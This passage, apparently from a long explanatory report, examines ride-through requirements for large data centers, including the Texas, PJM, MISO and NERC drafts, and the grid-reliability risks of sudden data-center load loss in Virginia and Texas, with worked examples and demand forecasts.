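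NERC is also replacing its process for writing standards, which could delay this work. In August, the Standards Committee halted a dozen lower-priority projects so NERC could reconsider them under the new process. One of these projects concerned the EMT simulations that planners need for single-phase faults. Meier warned that plans to retire the committee made it uncertain when work on the two additional requests would begin.

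The first phase took about eight months from the committee's approval to the filing. At that pace, a ride-through standard begun in early 2027 would reach FERC late that year and probably not bind anyone before 2028. It could take longer, since the drafting team can't just adapt existing wording and some owners would have to reprogram or replace equipment. In 2024, a draft ride-through standard for solar farms, wind farms and batteries failed to win enough votes. NERC's board then invoked a special rule for standards that FERC has ordered, which led to a technical conference and a revised draft. That draft passed a new ballot, and the board adopted it that October.

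A vote on data centers may be easier to win, because most voters would be power companies that benefit from the rule without bearing its main costs. If the vote failed, the board might not be able to use the same special rule. For the second phase, FERC has ordered NERC to submit a plan but has not yet set a deadline for a ride-through standard.

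## How long should a data center have to stay connected during a disturbance?

NERC has put off a national ride-through rule, but some grid operators have gone ahead with their own. Texas regulators approved one on July 9, 2026, and PJM filed a proposal with FERC on November 16. Both would make a large data center stay connected through brief voltage dips and return to at least 90% of its earlier demand within two seconds. The required time is shortest for the deepest dips, at 0.15 seconds in Texas and 0.25 seconds in PJM's September draft. The dips in the Virginia events were shorter than both, each lasting less than a tenth of a second.

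### How a ride-through rule works

The core of such a rule is a curve of voltage against time. For each depth of dip, it gives the period for which a site has to stay connected. If the voltage recovers sooner, the site may not disconnect, and if the dip lasts longer, the site is free to leave. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) has the full text of the Texas rule, known as NOGRR282, with this curve:

| Voltage at the connection point | Minimum time connected | What the site's demand may do |
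|---|---|---|
| Above 1.20 p.u. | None | The site may disconnect |
| 1.10–1.20 p.u. | 1 second | Stay at its earlier level |
| 0.90–1.10 p.u. | No limit | Stay at its earlier level |
| 0.80–0.90 p.u. | 2 seconds | Fall in proportion to the voltage |
| 0.50–0.80 p.u. | 0.5 seconds | Fall in proportion to the voltage, with exceptions |
| 0.35–0.50 p.u. | 0.25 seconds | Fall as far as necessary |
| Below 0.35 p.u. | 0.15 seconds | Fall as far as necessary; cooling may trip |

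A data center can stay connected without exposing its servers to the voltage dip. In a deep dip, its batteries can power all the servers, as they do now, provided the site's demand on the grid comes back quickly.

In a moderate dip, the site has to keep drawing some power from the grid. If voltage falls to 0.6 p.u., a 300 MW campus could reduce its demand to 0.6 × 300 = 180 MW, which would keep its current at the normal level. Drawing the full 300 MW would take 167% of the normal current. The Texas rule caps current at 150% of the normal maximum, for no more than half a second.

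The recovery requirement matters as much as the curve. Without one, a site could technically stay connected while its servers ran on batteries for an hour. ESIG's *Integrating Large Loads Performance Requirements* warns that load that stays low after a fault could cause frequency excursions, overloaded equipment and cascading outages.

In Texas, ERCOT requires a site to stay connected indefinitely while the frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz, and for 299 seconds if it goes beyond that range but stays between 57.5 and 63 Hz. The wider allowance on the high side makes sense for load, because disconnecting a data center raises the frequency, which worsens a high frequency but helps correct a low one. The July 2026 event in Virginia reached only 60.092 Hz, less than a tenth of the way from the normal 60 Hz to the top of the range in which a Texas site must stay connected indefinitely.

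### How the rules compare

The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has also drafted a rule. NERC's working group on large loads has drafted one too, as part of its request for a national standard.

| | Texas rule | PJM's September draft | MISO draft | NERC draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time connected in the deepest dips | 0.15 s | 0.25 s | 0.15 s | 0.25 s |
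| Time to return to 90% of demand | 2 s | 2 s | 1 s | – |
| Frequency limits for 299 s | 57.5–63.0 Hz | 57.0–61.8 Hz | 57.0–61.8 Hz | – |
| Minimum size | 75 MW | 50 MW, at 100 kV or above | – | 50 MW, at 100 kV or above, under NERC's August registration criteria |
| Existing sites | Mostly exempt | One year to comply | – | For the drafting team to decide |

The PJM column comes from PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026). The MISO and NERC curves come from charts that Egan and Choi showed PJM's members, and a dash marks a point missing from those charts. For the Texas rule to apply, computing must also make up at least half of the site's demand, according to conference slides published by NERC (2026).

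PJM's draft is stricter than the Texas rule. It would require a site to stay connected if a breaker failed and the voltage stayed at 0.2 p.u. for 0.2 seconds, while the Texas rule would let the site disconnect. PJM would also require every site to keep drawing power in proportion to the voltage down to 0.5 p.u. ERCOT asks for this only "if capable" from sites that complete their connection requirements by January 1, 2028. Later sites must either do it or use a faster transfer scheme that brings demand back to 90% within half a second. Many UPS units now switch to battery at about 0.7 p.u., so the requirement to keep drawing power down to 0.5 p.u. affects ordinary equipment.

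The national rule may end up close to the Texas one. One of the eight recommendations in NERC's draft white paper, *Large Load Disturbance Performance*, is to use NOGRR282 as a baseline for requirements across NERC's territory, Henry reports. The curves wouldn't be identical, since the draft calls for 0.25 seconds in the deepest dips.

These curves cover frequency and the size of the voltage, but switching a line can also abruptly shift the timing of the voltage wave. ESIG's *Large Load Performance Requirements* (2026) treats withstanding such a "phase jump" as a separate requirement. If a UPS registers the shift as a failure, it could disconnect even though the voltage never left the permitted range.

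### Testing one dip, then six

Suppose the voltage at the 300 MW campus falls to 0.4 p.u. for 50 milliseconds. The shortest limit on any of the four curves is 150 milliseconds, so the campus must stay connected under all of them. Under the Texas and PJM rules, its servers may switch entirely to battery, but the campus must be drawing at least 270 MW within two seconds of the voltage recovering. MISO would allow only one second.

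Whether the campus complies could depend on its cooling. If its 60 MW of cooling and other equipment drops out and takes five seconds to restart, the campus can reach only 240 MW in time, or 80% of its original load. Texas and PJM excuse cooling load only when the voltage falls below 0.35 p.u. The requirement would therefore be easier to meet after a deeper dip, to 0.3 p.u., because the tripped cooling would no longer count and the campus would need only 90% of 240 MW, or 216 MW.

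Suppose the same dip occurs six times in 82 seconds, as in July 2024. Each dip is well within the curve, but together they last 0.3 seconds, longer than the 0.25 seconds for which Texas and PJM require a site to stay connected at this depth. The curve doesn't specify whether the times add up. PJM's draft makes them cumulative over ten minutes for frequency but has no such provision for voltage. A curve also doesn't address a counter that disconnects the site after the third dip, even though the equipment has tolerated each one.

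ERCOT therefore added a separate clause that bars a site from disconnecting solely because of the number of dips if it has to ride through each one. If equipment limits make a dip counter unavoidable, the site must be able to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds. PJM's draft has nearly the same wording.

Utilities in PJM's territory already had rules on repeated dips. Dominion's rule, described earlier, covers six reclosing attempts. AEP requires sites to ride through at least two consecutive voltage excursions outside 0.92–1.05 p.u., according to Egan and Choi, and its real-time reliability staff must approve any exception. A campus whose equipment counts dips and disconnects at the third could still meet AEP's minimum.

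The minimum of six dips also leaves no margin for faults like those in July 2024 and July 2026, which each produced six dips in just over 80 seconds. If a storm damaged a second line in the same 90 seconds and caused more dips, a site relying on the equipment exception could disconnect without breaking the rule.

The recovery clause is also unclear about repeated dips. The rules require a site to return to 90% of its "pre-disturbance" consumption. In 2024, the second dip came half a second after the first, when a site with two seconds to recover might still have been drawing almost nothing. The baseline should be consumption before the first dip, since otherwise the site would have to return to only 90% of almost nothing. ERCOT and PJM could make this clear by stating that a fault and its reclosing attempts count as one disturbance. But the Texas rule allows each device only one load transfer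 per disturbance under the faster scheme, so ERCOT would then have to relax that limit or some equipment could fail at the second dip.

### FERC's order and PJM's filing

PJM developed its proposal partly in response to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), issued on June 18. Section 206 allows FERC to replace a grid operator's tariff, which sets the rates and terms for using its network, if FERC finds the tariff unjust or unreasonable. FERC preliminarily found that PJM's tariff appeared unjust or unreasonable, and gave PJM and its transmission owners 60 days to defend the tariff or explain how they would fix it.

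Most of the order concerns how PJM handles applications and who pays for new lines. FERC mentions ride-through in only one sentence, saying it is "concerned" that the tariff has no ride-through or ramp-rate requirements. Nearby passages mention the lack of fast monitoring equipment and of any requirement to let PJM disconnect large loads remotely. FERC did not specify a curve or a recovery time.

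The order also affects who has to comply. FERC regulates transmission service, while states regulate retail sales, so its order addresses the obligations of the "transmission customer" that buys service on the data center's behalf, often a utility. PJM's draft likewise makes that customer responsible for ensuring that the data center meets the requirements. In Texas, ERCOT placed the duty directly on the data center.

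PJM's November filing would take effect on January 16, 2027, according to *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026), an article on its news site, PJM Inside Lines. The main visible change from September's draft planning manual is the dates. The draft started on November 1, 2026, and gave existing sites until November 1, 2027. Those sites would now have until January 16, 2028, or one year after they begin commercial operation, whichever is later. PJM said in the draft that it was exploring extensions, but it kept the one-year period.

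PJM's summary of the filing reports no change to the curve or the recovery time. It gives the 50 MW threshold without the 100 kV minimum, and it doesn't mention a clause in the draft that would let PJM require an existing site that was contributing to instability to comply within 90 days. FERC does not appear to have ruled on the filing by early December.

PJM says the requirements would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centers had been following them. This is plausible, because the dips the fault produced were short and few enough for the rules to cover. But the rules would have had to apply to existing sites, since a Texas-style exemption would have excused many of the data centers that disconnected.

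### How a site can comply

Changing settings is probably the cheapest option. An owner can remove the three-dip counter or raise its limit. The battery should have enough capacity for this. Six dips, each followed by a full two-second return, would use about 12 seconds of it, or 4% if the battery can carry the servers for five minutes.

The servers also have to return to grid power faster. After a long dip, the UPS design described earlier waits one second and then takes ten seconds to ramp up. Two seconds after the voltage recovered, only 10% of the server load would be back. For the campus to reach 270 MW by then with its cooling running, the ramp would have to take no more than about 1.1 seconds. Whether an owner can shorten the ramp just by changing a setting depends on the UPS and the equipment that supplies it.

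UPS designs differ in how hard they are to adapt. Diesel rotary systems would need automatic controls to replace manual switching. If the campus used 3.5 kW rack-level units, it would have almost 70,000 of them. A software update could change them all, but a mistake in the update would affect the whole site at once.

Meeting the proportional requirement is more likely to require new hardware or control software, because the UPS has to draw part of its power from the weakened grid and the rest from its battery. Cooling systems need separate upgrades, such as less sensitive motor drives and devices that hold a motor's magnetic switch closed during a voltage dip.

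An owner could instead put a large battery system between the grid and the whole site, including the cooling. Supplying 300 MW for two seconds takes only about 170 kilowatt-hours, but the power electronics have to handle all 300 MW, and they account for much of the cost. The battery could also smooth the demand swings of AI training, which would help justify the expense. Talukdar and colleagues' simulated site used a similar approach.

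### What data center owners object to

Opponents in Texas questioned whether suitable equipment was available, whether ERCOT had the authority to impose the rule, and how much it would cost. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, opposed "rapid implementation" without "a much more substantiated, engineered solution" in its *NOGRR Comments* (2026). It said there were several viable ways to address ride-through and asked for a process with engineering support to work through them. Google supported the group's position.

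ERCOT replied that it had consulted the industry since 2023 and had designed the limits to be "achievable with modern power systems" (*New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities*, 2026). It acknowledged that some sites might have to change their equipment. The formal process took only about eight months, from ERCOT's proposal in November 2025 to approval, so both sides have a point about the pace.

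The Coalition also wanted the voltage rule to cover only a site's computing equipment, or 70% of its total load, according to ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) of March 27. At the campus, a 70% limit would have excluded 90 MW, which is more than its entire cooling load. The final rule excuses cooling only in the deepest voltage dips. This is a reasonable compromise because motors are hard to keep running at very low voltage. But if many sites each drop 60 MW of cooling, the grid still has a large surplus of power.

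Owners also worry about damage to servers. High voltage is a harder problem than low voltage, which a UPS can isolate the servers from. The Texas and PJM rules require a site to keep drawing its normal power for one second at up to 1.2 p.u., while the ITIC curve allows computing equipment only half a second at that level. A UPS whose converters sit between the grid and the servers can let the site meet both limits, but one running in eco mode may not.

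Until January 1, 2028, ERCOT allows a site to switch to backup power if the voltage stays above 1.08 p.u. for at least five seconds and sensitive equipment needs protection. PJM's September draft has no such exception. PJM attributed the second loss in July 2026 to high voltage, so it had good reason to omit one.

Technology companies say the Texas rule could cost them billions of dollars, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. ERCOT's estimate of $600,000 to $750,000 a year covers only its own staff. If the total were $2 billion, spread over the 14,123 MW of large loads that had approved planning studies in Texas in February 2026, it would be about $142,000 per megawatt. That would add less than 2% to the cost of a new data center, which is typically more than $10 million per megawatt before chips. The cost could be much higher for an older site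 that had to replace working equipment.

Suppliers of that equipment see the rule differently. In *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, Cooper (2026) argues that "firm, predictable regulation" can protect the grid without slowing development, and says the first sites built to the Texas standard are about to open. Stricter rules could bring more business to ON.energy, the power infrastructure developer that Cooper runs, and to Verrus, which sells the design that Talukdar and colleagues tested. But in its comments on the Texas rule, Tesla, which makes grid batteries, asked for exceptions for certain frequency deviations. The suppliers' engineering may still be sound, but independent tests at working data centers would be better evidence than a supplier's assurance that compliance is easy.

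Texas Industrial Energy Consumers, which represents large industrial customers, argued that ERCOT had no legal authority to impose standards on any retail customer, including data centers, and proposed replacing "requirements" with "guidance". ERCOT rejected this in its *NOGRR Comments* (2026) of April 24. The only two votes against the rule in ERCOT's Technical Advisory Committee came from a steelmaker and an industrial gas company. Neither explained its vote, but they may have been thinking of their own plants, because ERCOT plans ride-through rules for other large loads. ERCOT's board approved the rule unanimously, and the state's Public Utility Commission voted 5–0.

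### Whether existing sites should have to comply

Texas exempts sites that were running, or had ERCOT's written approval to start, by November 14, 2025. Projects that had signed agreements and arranged funding for their grid connection by then can also qualify if they meet further conditions. A site loses its exemption if it later makes a large enough modification. ERCOT says it may ask exempt sites to cut consumption at times to protect the grid.

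The cutoff falls almost eight months before regulators approved the rule. The power company Vistra, the developer Intersect Power and the Texas Blockchain Council argued that this made the rule retroactive, because developers who signed contracts in the meantime could not have known the final requirements. Vistra proposed a cutoff of July 10, 2026, the day after approval. The Data Center Coalition first asked for January 2027 and later for June 30, 2026. ERCOT kept its date. A later date would have rewarded developers who hurried to sign before the rule took effect, but developers who had ordered equipment in early 2026 had a fair complaint.

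A broad exemption would be riskier for PJM, which already serves about 10,000 MW of large computational load, more than two and a half times what it lost in July. If those sites kept their settings, a similar fault could cause a similar loss even if new data centers performed well. David Souder of PJM told members that the requirements should be "in place before the load comes on the system", Utility Dive reported, but much of the load is already connected.

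FERC's order may complicate this, because FERC wrote that it did not intend to "disrupt existing commercial arrangements" and wanted prospective reforms with a reasonable implementation period. Owners could use that language to argue that one year is too short, or that the rule should not apply to them. PJM could answer that FERC was writing about commercial contracts, and that changing a counter does not affect a site's contract to buy power. That answer is weaker where compliance would require replacing a UPS. PJM said in September that it would work with existing sites on a transition plan (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events*, 2026).

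In Texas, a site that fails to ride through a disturbance faces no immediate penalty, as Utility Dive noted. It has 90 days from ERCOT's request to find the cause, another 90 to submit a plan, and 180 more to carry it out. A faulty setting could remain in place for almost a year, or longer with ERCOT's consent. But if ERCOT finds an imminent risk to reliability, it can disconnect the site until the owner shows that the site complies, which is probably a more serious threat to most owners than a fine.

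### What happened with solar and wind farms

Grid operators have dealt with a similar problem in the inverters that connect solar farms, wind farms and batteries to the grid. NERC issued an alert about these inverters in May 2025. In August 2016, faults caused by the Blue Cut fire in Southern California reduced solar output by almost 1,200 MW. NERC found that many inverters had misread the distorted voltage wave as a drop in frequency and tripped almost immediately. Others had stopped supplying power because the voltage was low.

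As part of the remedy, manufacturers added a delay so that inverters would no longer trip on a momentary frequency reading. The Texas and PJM rules likewise forbid data centers to trip on an instantaneous frequency measurement.

FERC did not approve a binding national rule, NERC's ride-through standard for inverters (PRC-029-1), until July 2025, almost nine years after the fire. In August 2026, Texas RE reported that NERC had issued a guide to enforcement discretion for the standard, but guidance on implementing it was still in draft.

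The inverter curve is more demanding than the ones for data centers. In Egan and Choi's comparison, inverters without special limits on their auxiliary equipment must stay connected for 0.32 seconds in the deepest dips and up to six seconds in shallow ones, compared with 0.25 and two seconds for data centers in PJM's draft. This suggests that power electronics can tolerate longer dips than the draft would require, but it doesn't prove that existing UPS units can, because engineers built them to protect servers.

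Data centers also have less incentive than solar farms to stay connected. A solar farm that trips loses sales, so its owner has some reason to fix the problem even without a rule, whereas a data center that trips keeps running on its batteries.

PRC-029-1 also lets owners of older plants claim an exemption if they document a hardware limit that prevents compliance. The same approach would suit data centers better than a cutoff date, because it would exempt an old rotary UPS that can't return to grid power quickly but not a three-dip counter that a technician could reprogram.

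## How great is the danger of a blackout?

The alert is about sudden changes in demand. That danger is separate from a power shortage on the hottest or coldest days, but news reports often merge the two. Brandon Owens, founder of the energy data platform AIxEnergy.io, points out that a data center can pay for its own generation and grid upgrades and still stop drawing power from the grid when a power line fails.

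The two dangers tend to come at different times. When ERCOT looked for the conditions in which the Texas grid could withstand the least loss of load, it picked 2:47 a.m. on March 12, 2024, according to its *FAQ* (2025). ERCOT's monthly newsletter (2025) put the highest risk of a shortage in August 2025 between 8 and 9 p.m. The dangers also need different remedies, since more power plants would not have kept Virginia's data centers on the grid and reprogramming a UPS does not add to the power supply.

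### How much load Texas can lose at once

ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026), a notice sent to power companies in June, puts the limit at 3,200 MW, up from 2,600 MW a year earlier.

ERCOT based the earlier limit on the worst conditions it found in its records. When load disappears, power plants and batteries have to cut their output, and a plant already near its minimum can't cut much. Frequency changes fastest when few heavy machines are spinning, but wind and solar power are usually plentiful then and can be turned down. ERCOT therefore chose a night with a moderate amount of spinning machinery but the least room to cut output. It also assumed that the lost load would stay off.

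In such conditions, losing more than 2,600 MW could push the frequency above 60.4 Hz, threatening generators and setting off a cascading outage. This estimate comes from ERCOT's presentation to a University of Texas symposium, which Korgel and Wu (2025), in *Navigating the Unprecedented Energy Demands and Grid Reliability Challenges*, summarize. It implies a frequency response of

2,600 MW / 0.4 Hz = 650 MW per 0.1 Hz

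That is less than half the Texas median for 2024 but above the required minimum, which Texas RE gives as 412 MW per 0.1 Hz.

A 2022 event in West Texas suggests that such a weak response is realistic. At 3:50 a.m. on December 7, several related faults near Odessa cut demand by about 1,600 MW. The frequency rose to 60.235 Hz and took twelve and a half minutes to return to normal, according to *ERCOT Perspective on Large Load Modeling Needs* (Conto, 2025). Two generators producing 112 MW also tripped, reducing the surplus to about 1,490 MW. If the frequency started at 60 Hz, the response was about 630 MW per 0.1 Hz.

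If the grid responded as it did that night, losing 3,200 MW of load would raise the frequency to about 60.5 Hz. ERCOT's higher limit therefore makes sense only if the grid now responds better, or if ERCOT accepts a higher frequency. A better response is plausible because Texas has added many batteries, which can stop discharging or start charging almost instantly. ERCOT expected 924 MW of new storage in July 2025 alone.

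A blackout wouldn't necessarily follow if Texas exceeded the limit. NERC's standard for generator protection, PRC-024, bars frequency relays in Texas from tripping a power plant below 60.6 Hz. Between 60.6 and 61.6 Hz, they have to wait nine minutes before tripping it. On a day with the median response, losing 3,200 MW of demand would raise the frequency by only about 0.22 Hz. The limit is still a reasonable precaution because a fault could happen on a night when the response is weaker.

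### Why the Eastern Interconnection can lose more

| Event | Load lost | Rise in frequency | Rise per 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, December 2022 | 1,600 MW | 0.235 Hz | 0.147 Hz |
| Virginia, July 2024 | 1,500 MW | 0.047 Hz | 0.031 Hz |
| Virginia, July 2026 | 3,800 MW | 0.092 Hz | 0.024 Hz |

The Texas event moved the frequency about five times as far per megawatt as the Virginia events. The Eastern Interconnection has far more generators, so each absorbs a smaller share of the surplus. In July 2026, most of PJM's surplus flowed to neighboring grids within a minute. Texas has only a few direct-current links to other grids, and surplus power doesn't flow over them automatically. If Texas had lost 3,800 MW of demand on a night like the one in December 2022, its frequency would have reached about 60.6 Hz, where relays may begin counting down to a trip.

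Smaller grids are vulnerable to even smaller losses. Owens lists four events in Ireland, the largest a drop of 387 MW in May 2025. The Irish operators have proposed that data centers restore 90% of their demand within half a second after the voltage recovers, compared with two seconds in Texas.

Based on the July 2026 event, the East would have to lose roughly 16,500 MW of load for frequency to reach 60.4 Hz, if frequency rises in proportion to the loss. With the weakest response NERC measured in 2024, a loss of about 5,000 MW would be enough, but that figure is probably too pessimistic because it is based mostly on losses of generation. The two Virginia clusters that dropped load have a combined peak of about 6,400 MW. Losing all of this load in that morning's conditions would have raised frequency by about 0.16 Hz.

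Frequency is therefore unlikely to be the limiting factor in the East. Voltage in Northern Virginia could become dangerous, or nearby lines could overload, while frequency was still well within bounds.

### How a loss of load could spread

Suppose Texas suddenly loses 4,500 MW of data center demand and the frequency rises above 60.6 Hz. Some generators trip because of faulty settings or because their owners set them to protect the turbines. If 6,000 MW of generation disconnects, the 4,500 MW surplus becomes a 1,500 MW shortage. The frequency then falls, and relays may have to cut off homes and businesses to stop the fall. Data centers that reconnect at this point would worsen the shortage.

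PRC-024 makes this less likely, but relay settings don't always predict how a power plant will behave, as the unexpected trips of solar and wind farms showed.

High voltage can also spread an outage from one group of data centers to the next. If each megawatt lost causes r more megawatts to disconnect, and the process continues, the total is

total loss = first loss / (1 − r)

If each loss were 0.37 times the one before, the ratio in July 2026, the total would be 1.6 times the first loss. At a ratio of 0.8, it would be five times the first loss. In practice the ratio changes at every step, partly because the most sensitive sites disconnect first.

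High voltage can also trip generators. If those generators were absorbing reactive power, losing them raises the voltage further and threatens the ones that remain. This happened in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, when a cascade of rising voltage and disconnecting power plants blacked out nearly all of both countries. Data centers didn't start that blackout, but it shows that too much voltage can bring down a large grid.

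Lines can overload as well. Suppose a region generates 5,000 MW, uses 3,000 MW and exports the other 2,000 MW over lines with a safe limit of 2,500 MW. If 1,000 MW of local demand disappears, exports jump to 3,000 MW. To prevent an overload, operators must keep exports at or below 1,500 MW beforehand by running local power plants at lower output, which can be costly even if the demand never disappears. ERCOT has already lowered some of its limits because of this risk, according to ESIG's *Engaging with Large Loads*.

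### How close Texas is to its limit

ERCOT tested what would happen if large loads used all the power it had approved for them. *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads* (Cheng, 2026) describes simulations of three-phase short circuits at 147 places on the network, with about 20,000 MW of these loads. The protection worked normally each time.

Four groups of sites could drop more than 3,200 MW after a single fault. Two are mainly in North Central Texas and two in West Texas.

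| Group | Approved capacity | Load that could trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1, mainly North Central Texas | 6,684 MW | 5,957 MW |
| 2, North Central Texas | 6,510 MW | 5,791 MW |
| 3, mainly West Texas | 5,760 MW | 5,438 MW |
| 4, mainly West Texas | 6,141 MW | 5,914 MW |

The losses can't be added together. The four capacities sum to about 25,000 MW, more than the total ERCOT studied, so some sites must belong to more than one group.

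No group was using more than 3,200 MW in June, so none could yet cause a loss above the limit. But each group would reach that level at roughly half its approved capacity. Approved sites in Texas had used about that share at their combined peak by 2025. Losing a whole group at full capacity would raise the frequency by about 0.4 Hz even with the median response. The rise could be larger, since power plants may be unable to cut their output enough.

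New ride-through rules won't solve this soon. None of the sites in these groups meets the Texas rule, and *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (Huang, 2026) notes that the rule exempts most existing sites and many due to open soon. ERCOT also found that new transmission equipment wouldn't be effective for most of the faults it tested. A stronger grid shrinks the area where voltage dips, but developers can then build more data centers in that smaller area. Huang also says that paying power plants or batteries to cut output very quickly wouldn't be effective, although ERCOT was considering it a year earlier.

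Even a data center with perfect ride-through settings loses power if the fault is on its only line, and its lost load counts toward the 3,200 MW limit. If that site was drawing 800 MW, the sensitive sites nearby could drop only 2,400 MW before Texas reached the limit. For projects that submitted their studies after May 2025, ERCOT doesn't allow connections where one such failure would cut off more than 1,000 MW.

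ERCOT can still order a group to use less power before a fault occurs. It is preparing monitoring and mitigation plans for all four groups, and it can refuse to let a new site start without suitable operating limits. Huang has also proposed making 3,200 MW a formal planning limit. Planners would look for a transmission upgrade costing less than $200 million, and if they found none, they could restrict how much load connects. If these controls work, forced cuts to data centers' power use are more likely than a blackout in Texas.

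### Are ERCOT's assumptions too cautious?

Owners of large loads think the danger is overstated, according to Korgel and Wu. An earlier ERCOT study of West Texas gives this view some support. ERCOT modeled the electronic loads there at their full approved capacity of 3,055 MW, although their individual peaks added up to only 2,026 MW. It found that one fault could trip 1,500 to 2,500 MW, whereas the largest observed loss of such load was 432 MW.

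As a share of the load running, the 432 MW loss fits ERCOT's study. About 800 MW was running beforehand, so 54% of it dropped, within the study's range of 49–82%. Most of the difference in megawatts came from how much load was running. ERCOT also explained that Texas had not recently had a three-phase fault on a 345 kV line close to many of these sites. Three-phase faults are much rarer than single-phase ones, but planners have to prepare for them.

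Owners could help ERCOT make better estimates by supplying accurate models. Some said at the symposium that they were reluctant because a new model could trigger another study and delay their connection. ERCOT then has to use the cautious assumptions that owners dislike. The simplest solution would be a promise that a project won't lose its place in the queue for submitting a more accurate model unless the model reveals a serious problem.

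The limit probably changes little if the lost load returns within ten seconds, because the frequency usually peaks sooner than that. A fast UPS restart therefore helps only if it happens within the first few seconds.

### Alarm and calm

Ben Inskeep of Citizens Action Coalition, an Indiana consumer group, told Utility Dive that instability from data centers could become severe enough to cause "widespread blackouts". He has reason to worry, because the largest loss of data center load in Virginia grew from 1,500 to 3,800 MW in two years. NERC's 2026 *State of Reliability* counted two such losses above 1,000 MW in 2025 and many more above 100 MW, according to the American Public Power Association. NERC also found that events in Texas had become more frequent since 2023 with no sign of improvement, Savalia writes in Power Magazine.

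The data center industry has been more optimistic. Aaron Tinjum of the Data Center Coalition said in May that better communication had "greatly reduced" load transfers in Virginia and may have eliminated them in some instances. Marshall (2026) reported in *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*, for E&E News, that the group also said it knew of none in Texas caused by data centers. The Texas statement is broadly consistent with ERCOT's records, in which cryptocurrency mines caused most of the events. The Virginia statement looked much weaker eleven weeks later. Even if transfers had become rarer, one very large loss matters more to the grid than many small ones.

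The Coalition also asked regulators not to "single out one industry". The December 2022 event supports that request, since large electronic loads accounted for only about 162 MW of the 1,600 MW lost, while oil and gas facilities accounted for at least 420 MW. ERCOT responds that a breaker had failed and the fault lasted about a third of a second, long enough to affect every kind of customer. Computational loads drop out even during routine faults.

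The best reason for calm is that none of these losses has caused a wider outage. In July 2026, the frequency rose less than a quarter of the way to 60.4 Hz, and PJM restored its balance within nine minutes. But operators can't prevent a cascade that takes only seconds. The grid survived because it had enough margin when the fault occurred, so its survival is weak evidence that it could withstand a loss twice as large.

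A better reason for optimism is that owners can fix the problem once they know about it. Faults near one industrial site on the Texas coast repeatedly cut its demand by 400–700 MW between 2020 and 2023, and once raised the grid frequency to about 60.11 Hz. The owner changed the settings of its motor drives and controls, and as of July 2025 ERCOT had seen no such events there since 2023. Doing the same at hundreds of sites is difficult while developers keep opening new ones.

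A blackout would require several things to happen at once: a severe fault, many sensitive data centers running nearby, and little room for power plants to cut output. The last two tend to coincide at night, because data centers keep running when other demand is low. They then make up a larger share of the load just when many power plants are near their minimum output. The chance of a blackout on any given night is probably small, but it will grow if new sites open faster than owners fix existing ones.

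### How much demand will grow

In its January 2026 long-term assessment, which covers the danger of a power shortage, NERC projects that summer peak demand will rise by 224 GW over ten years, to 24% above the 2025 peak. New data centers account for most of the increase, Utility Dive reported. In PJM, data centers account for about 30 of the 32 GW of growth forecast between 2024 and 2030, according to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*.

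NERC has raised its forecast of ten-year growth in demand every year, from 55 GW in 2022 to 80 GW in 2023, 132 GW in 2024 and 224 GW in 2025, according to an infographic for its *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*. A forecast that has quadrupled in three years is a poor basis for precise plans. Power Magazine notes that NERC relies on utilities and system planners, who base their forecasts on requests and agreements to connect to the grid. The figures they supplied for the 2025 assessment date from the middle of that year.

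Many requests for grid connections never become data centers. Developers often apply in several places for one project, and some apply before they have customers or financing. In Texas, pending requests to connect large loads totaled more than 400 GW by June 2026, according to ERCOT (2026). That is about 70 times the operating load that Gravois reported in February.

Recent growth has also been much slower than the ten-year forecast, which averages 22 GW a year. According to Utility Dive, NERC expected a summer peak of about 865 GW in 2026, up from 842 GW in 2023, an increase of about 8 GW a year. Growth could still speed up as the largest campuses open. Marshall cites an Electric Power Research Institute estimate that data centers will use 9–17% of US electricity by 2030, and that range shows the uncertainty better than any single figure.

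Forecasts of supply are uncertain too. NERC's chief executive, Robb (2026), told Congress that 13 of 23 areas face supply challenges over the next decade. An analysis by the consultancy Grid Strategies, published by the environmental law group Earthjustice, found that NERC appeared to assume less new generation than other forecasters. If NERC has overestimated demand and underestimated supply, the shortage will be smaller than it projects.

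PJM's last two capacity auctions, in which power plants commit to be available in a future year, nonetheless fell short of its reliability requirement by 6,623 and 6,831 MW. PJM has lowered parts of its demand forecast, but it believes the grid could come under more stress through 2031 even if AI grows less than expected, because so many data centers are already under construction.

The coming winter looks safer. NERC said in November that the supply outlook had improved, although it expects demand to rise in 21 of 23 areas (Skinner, 2026, *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*). PJM (2026) expects 182,426 MW of capacity for a peak of about 147,500 MW plus 3,200 MW of exports. That leaves a margin of about 31,700 MW, and PJM will need some of it if power plants fail in the cold.

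Lower demand forecasts would reduce the danger of sudden load loss less than the danger of a shortage. A shortage depends on total demand across a wide area, but a sudden loss depends on how many sensitive sites a single fault can reach. Virginia already has enough sensitive sites to lose 3,800 MW, and ERCOT has already approved enough power for the four groups in Texas to exceed its limit.

During a shortage, the same backup equipment can help the grid. Skinner reports that grid operators can seek emergency authority from the US Department of Energy to order data centers to switch to their backup generators as a last resort. PJM has also asked FERC to let new large customers connect before they have secured enough new generation, provided PJM can cut their demand in an emergency. Operators can make these cuts gradually and warn power plants first, which they can't do when thousands of UPS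 units react to a fault.
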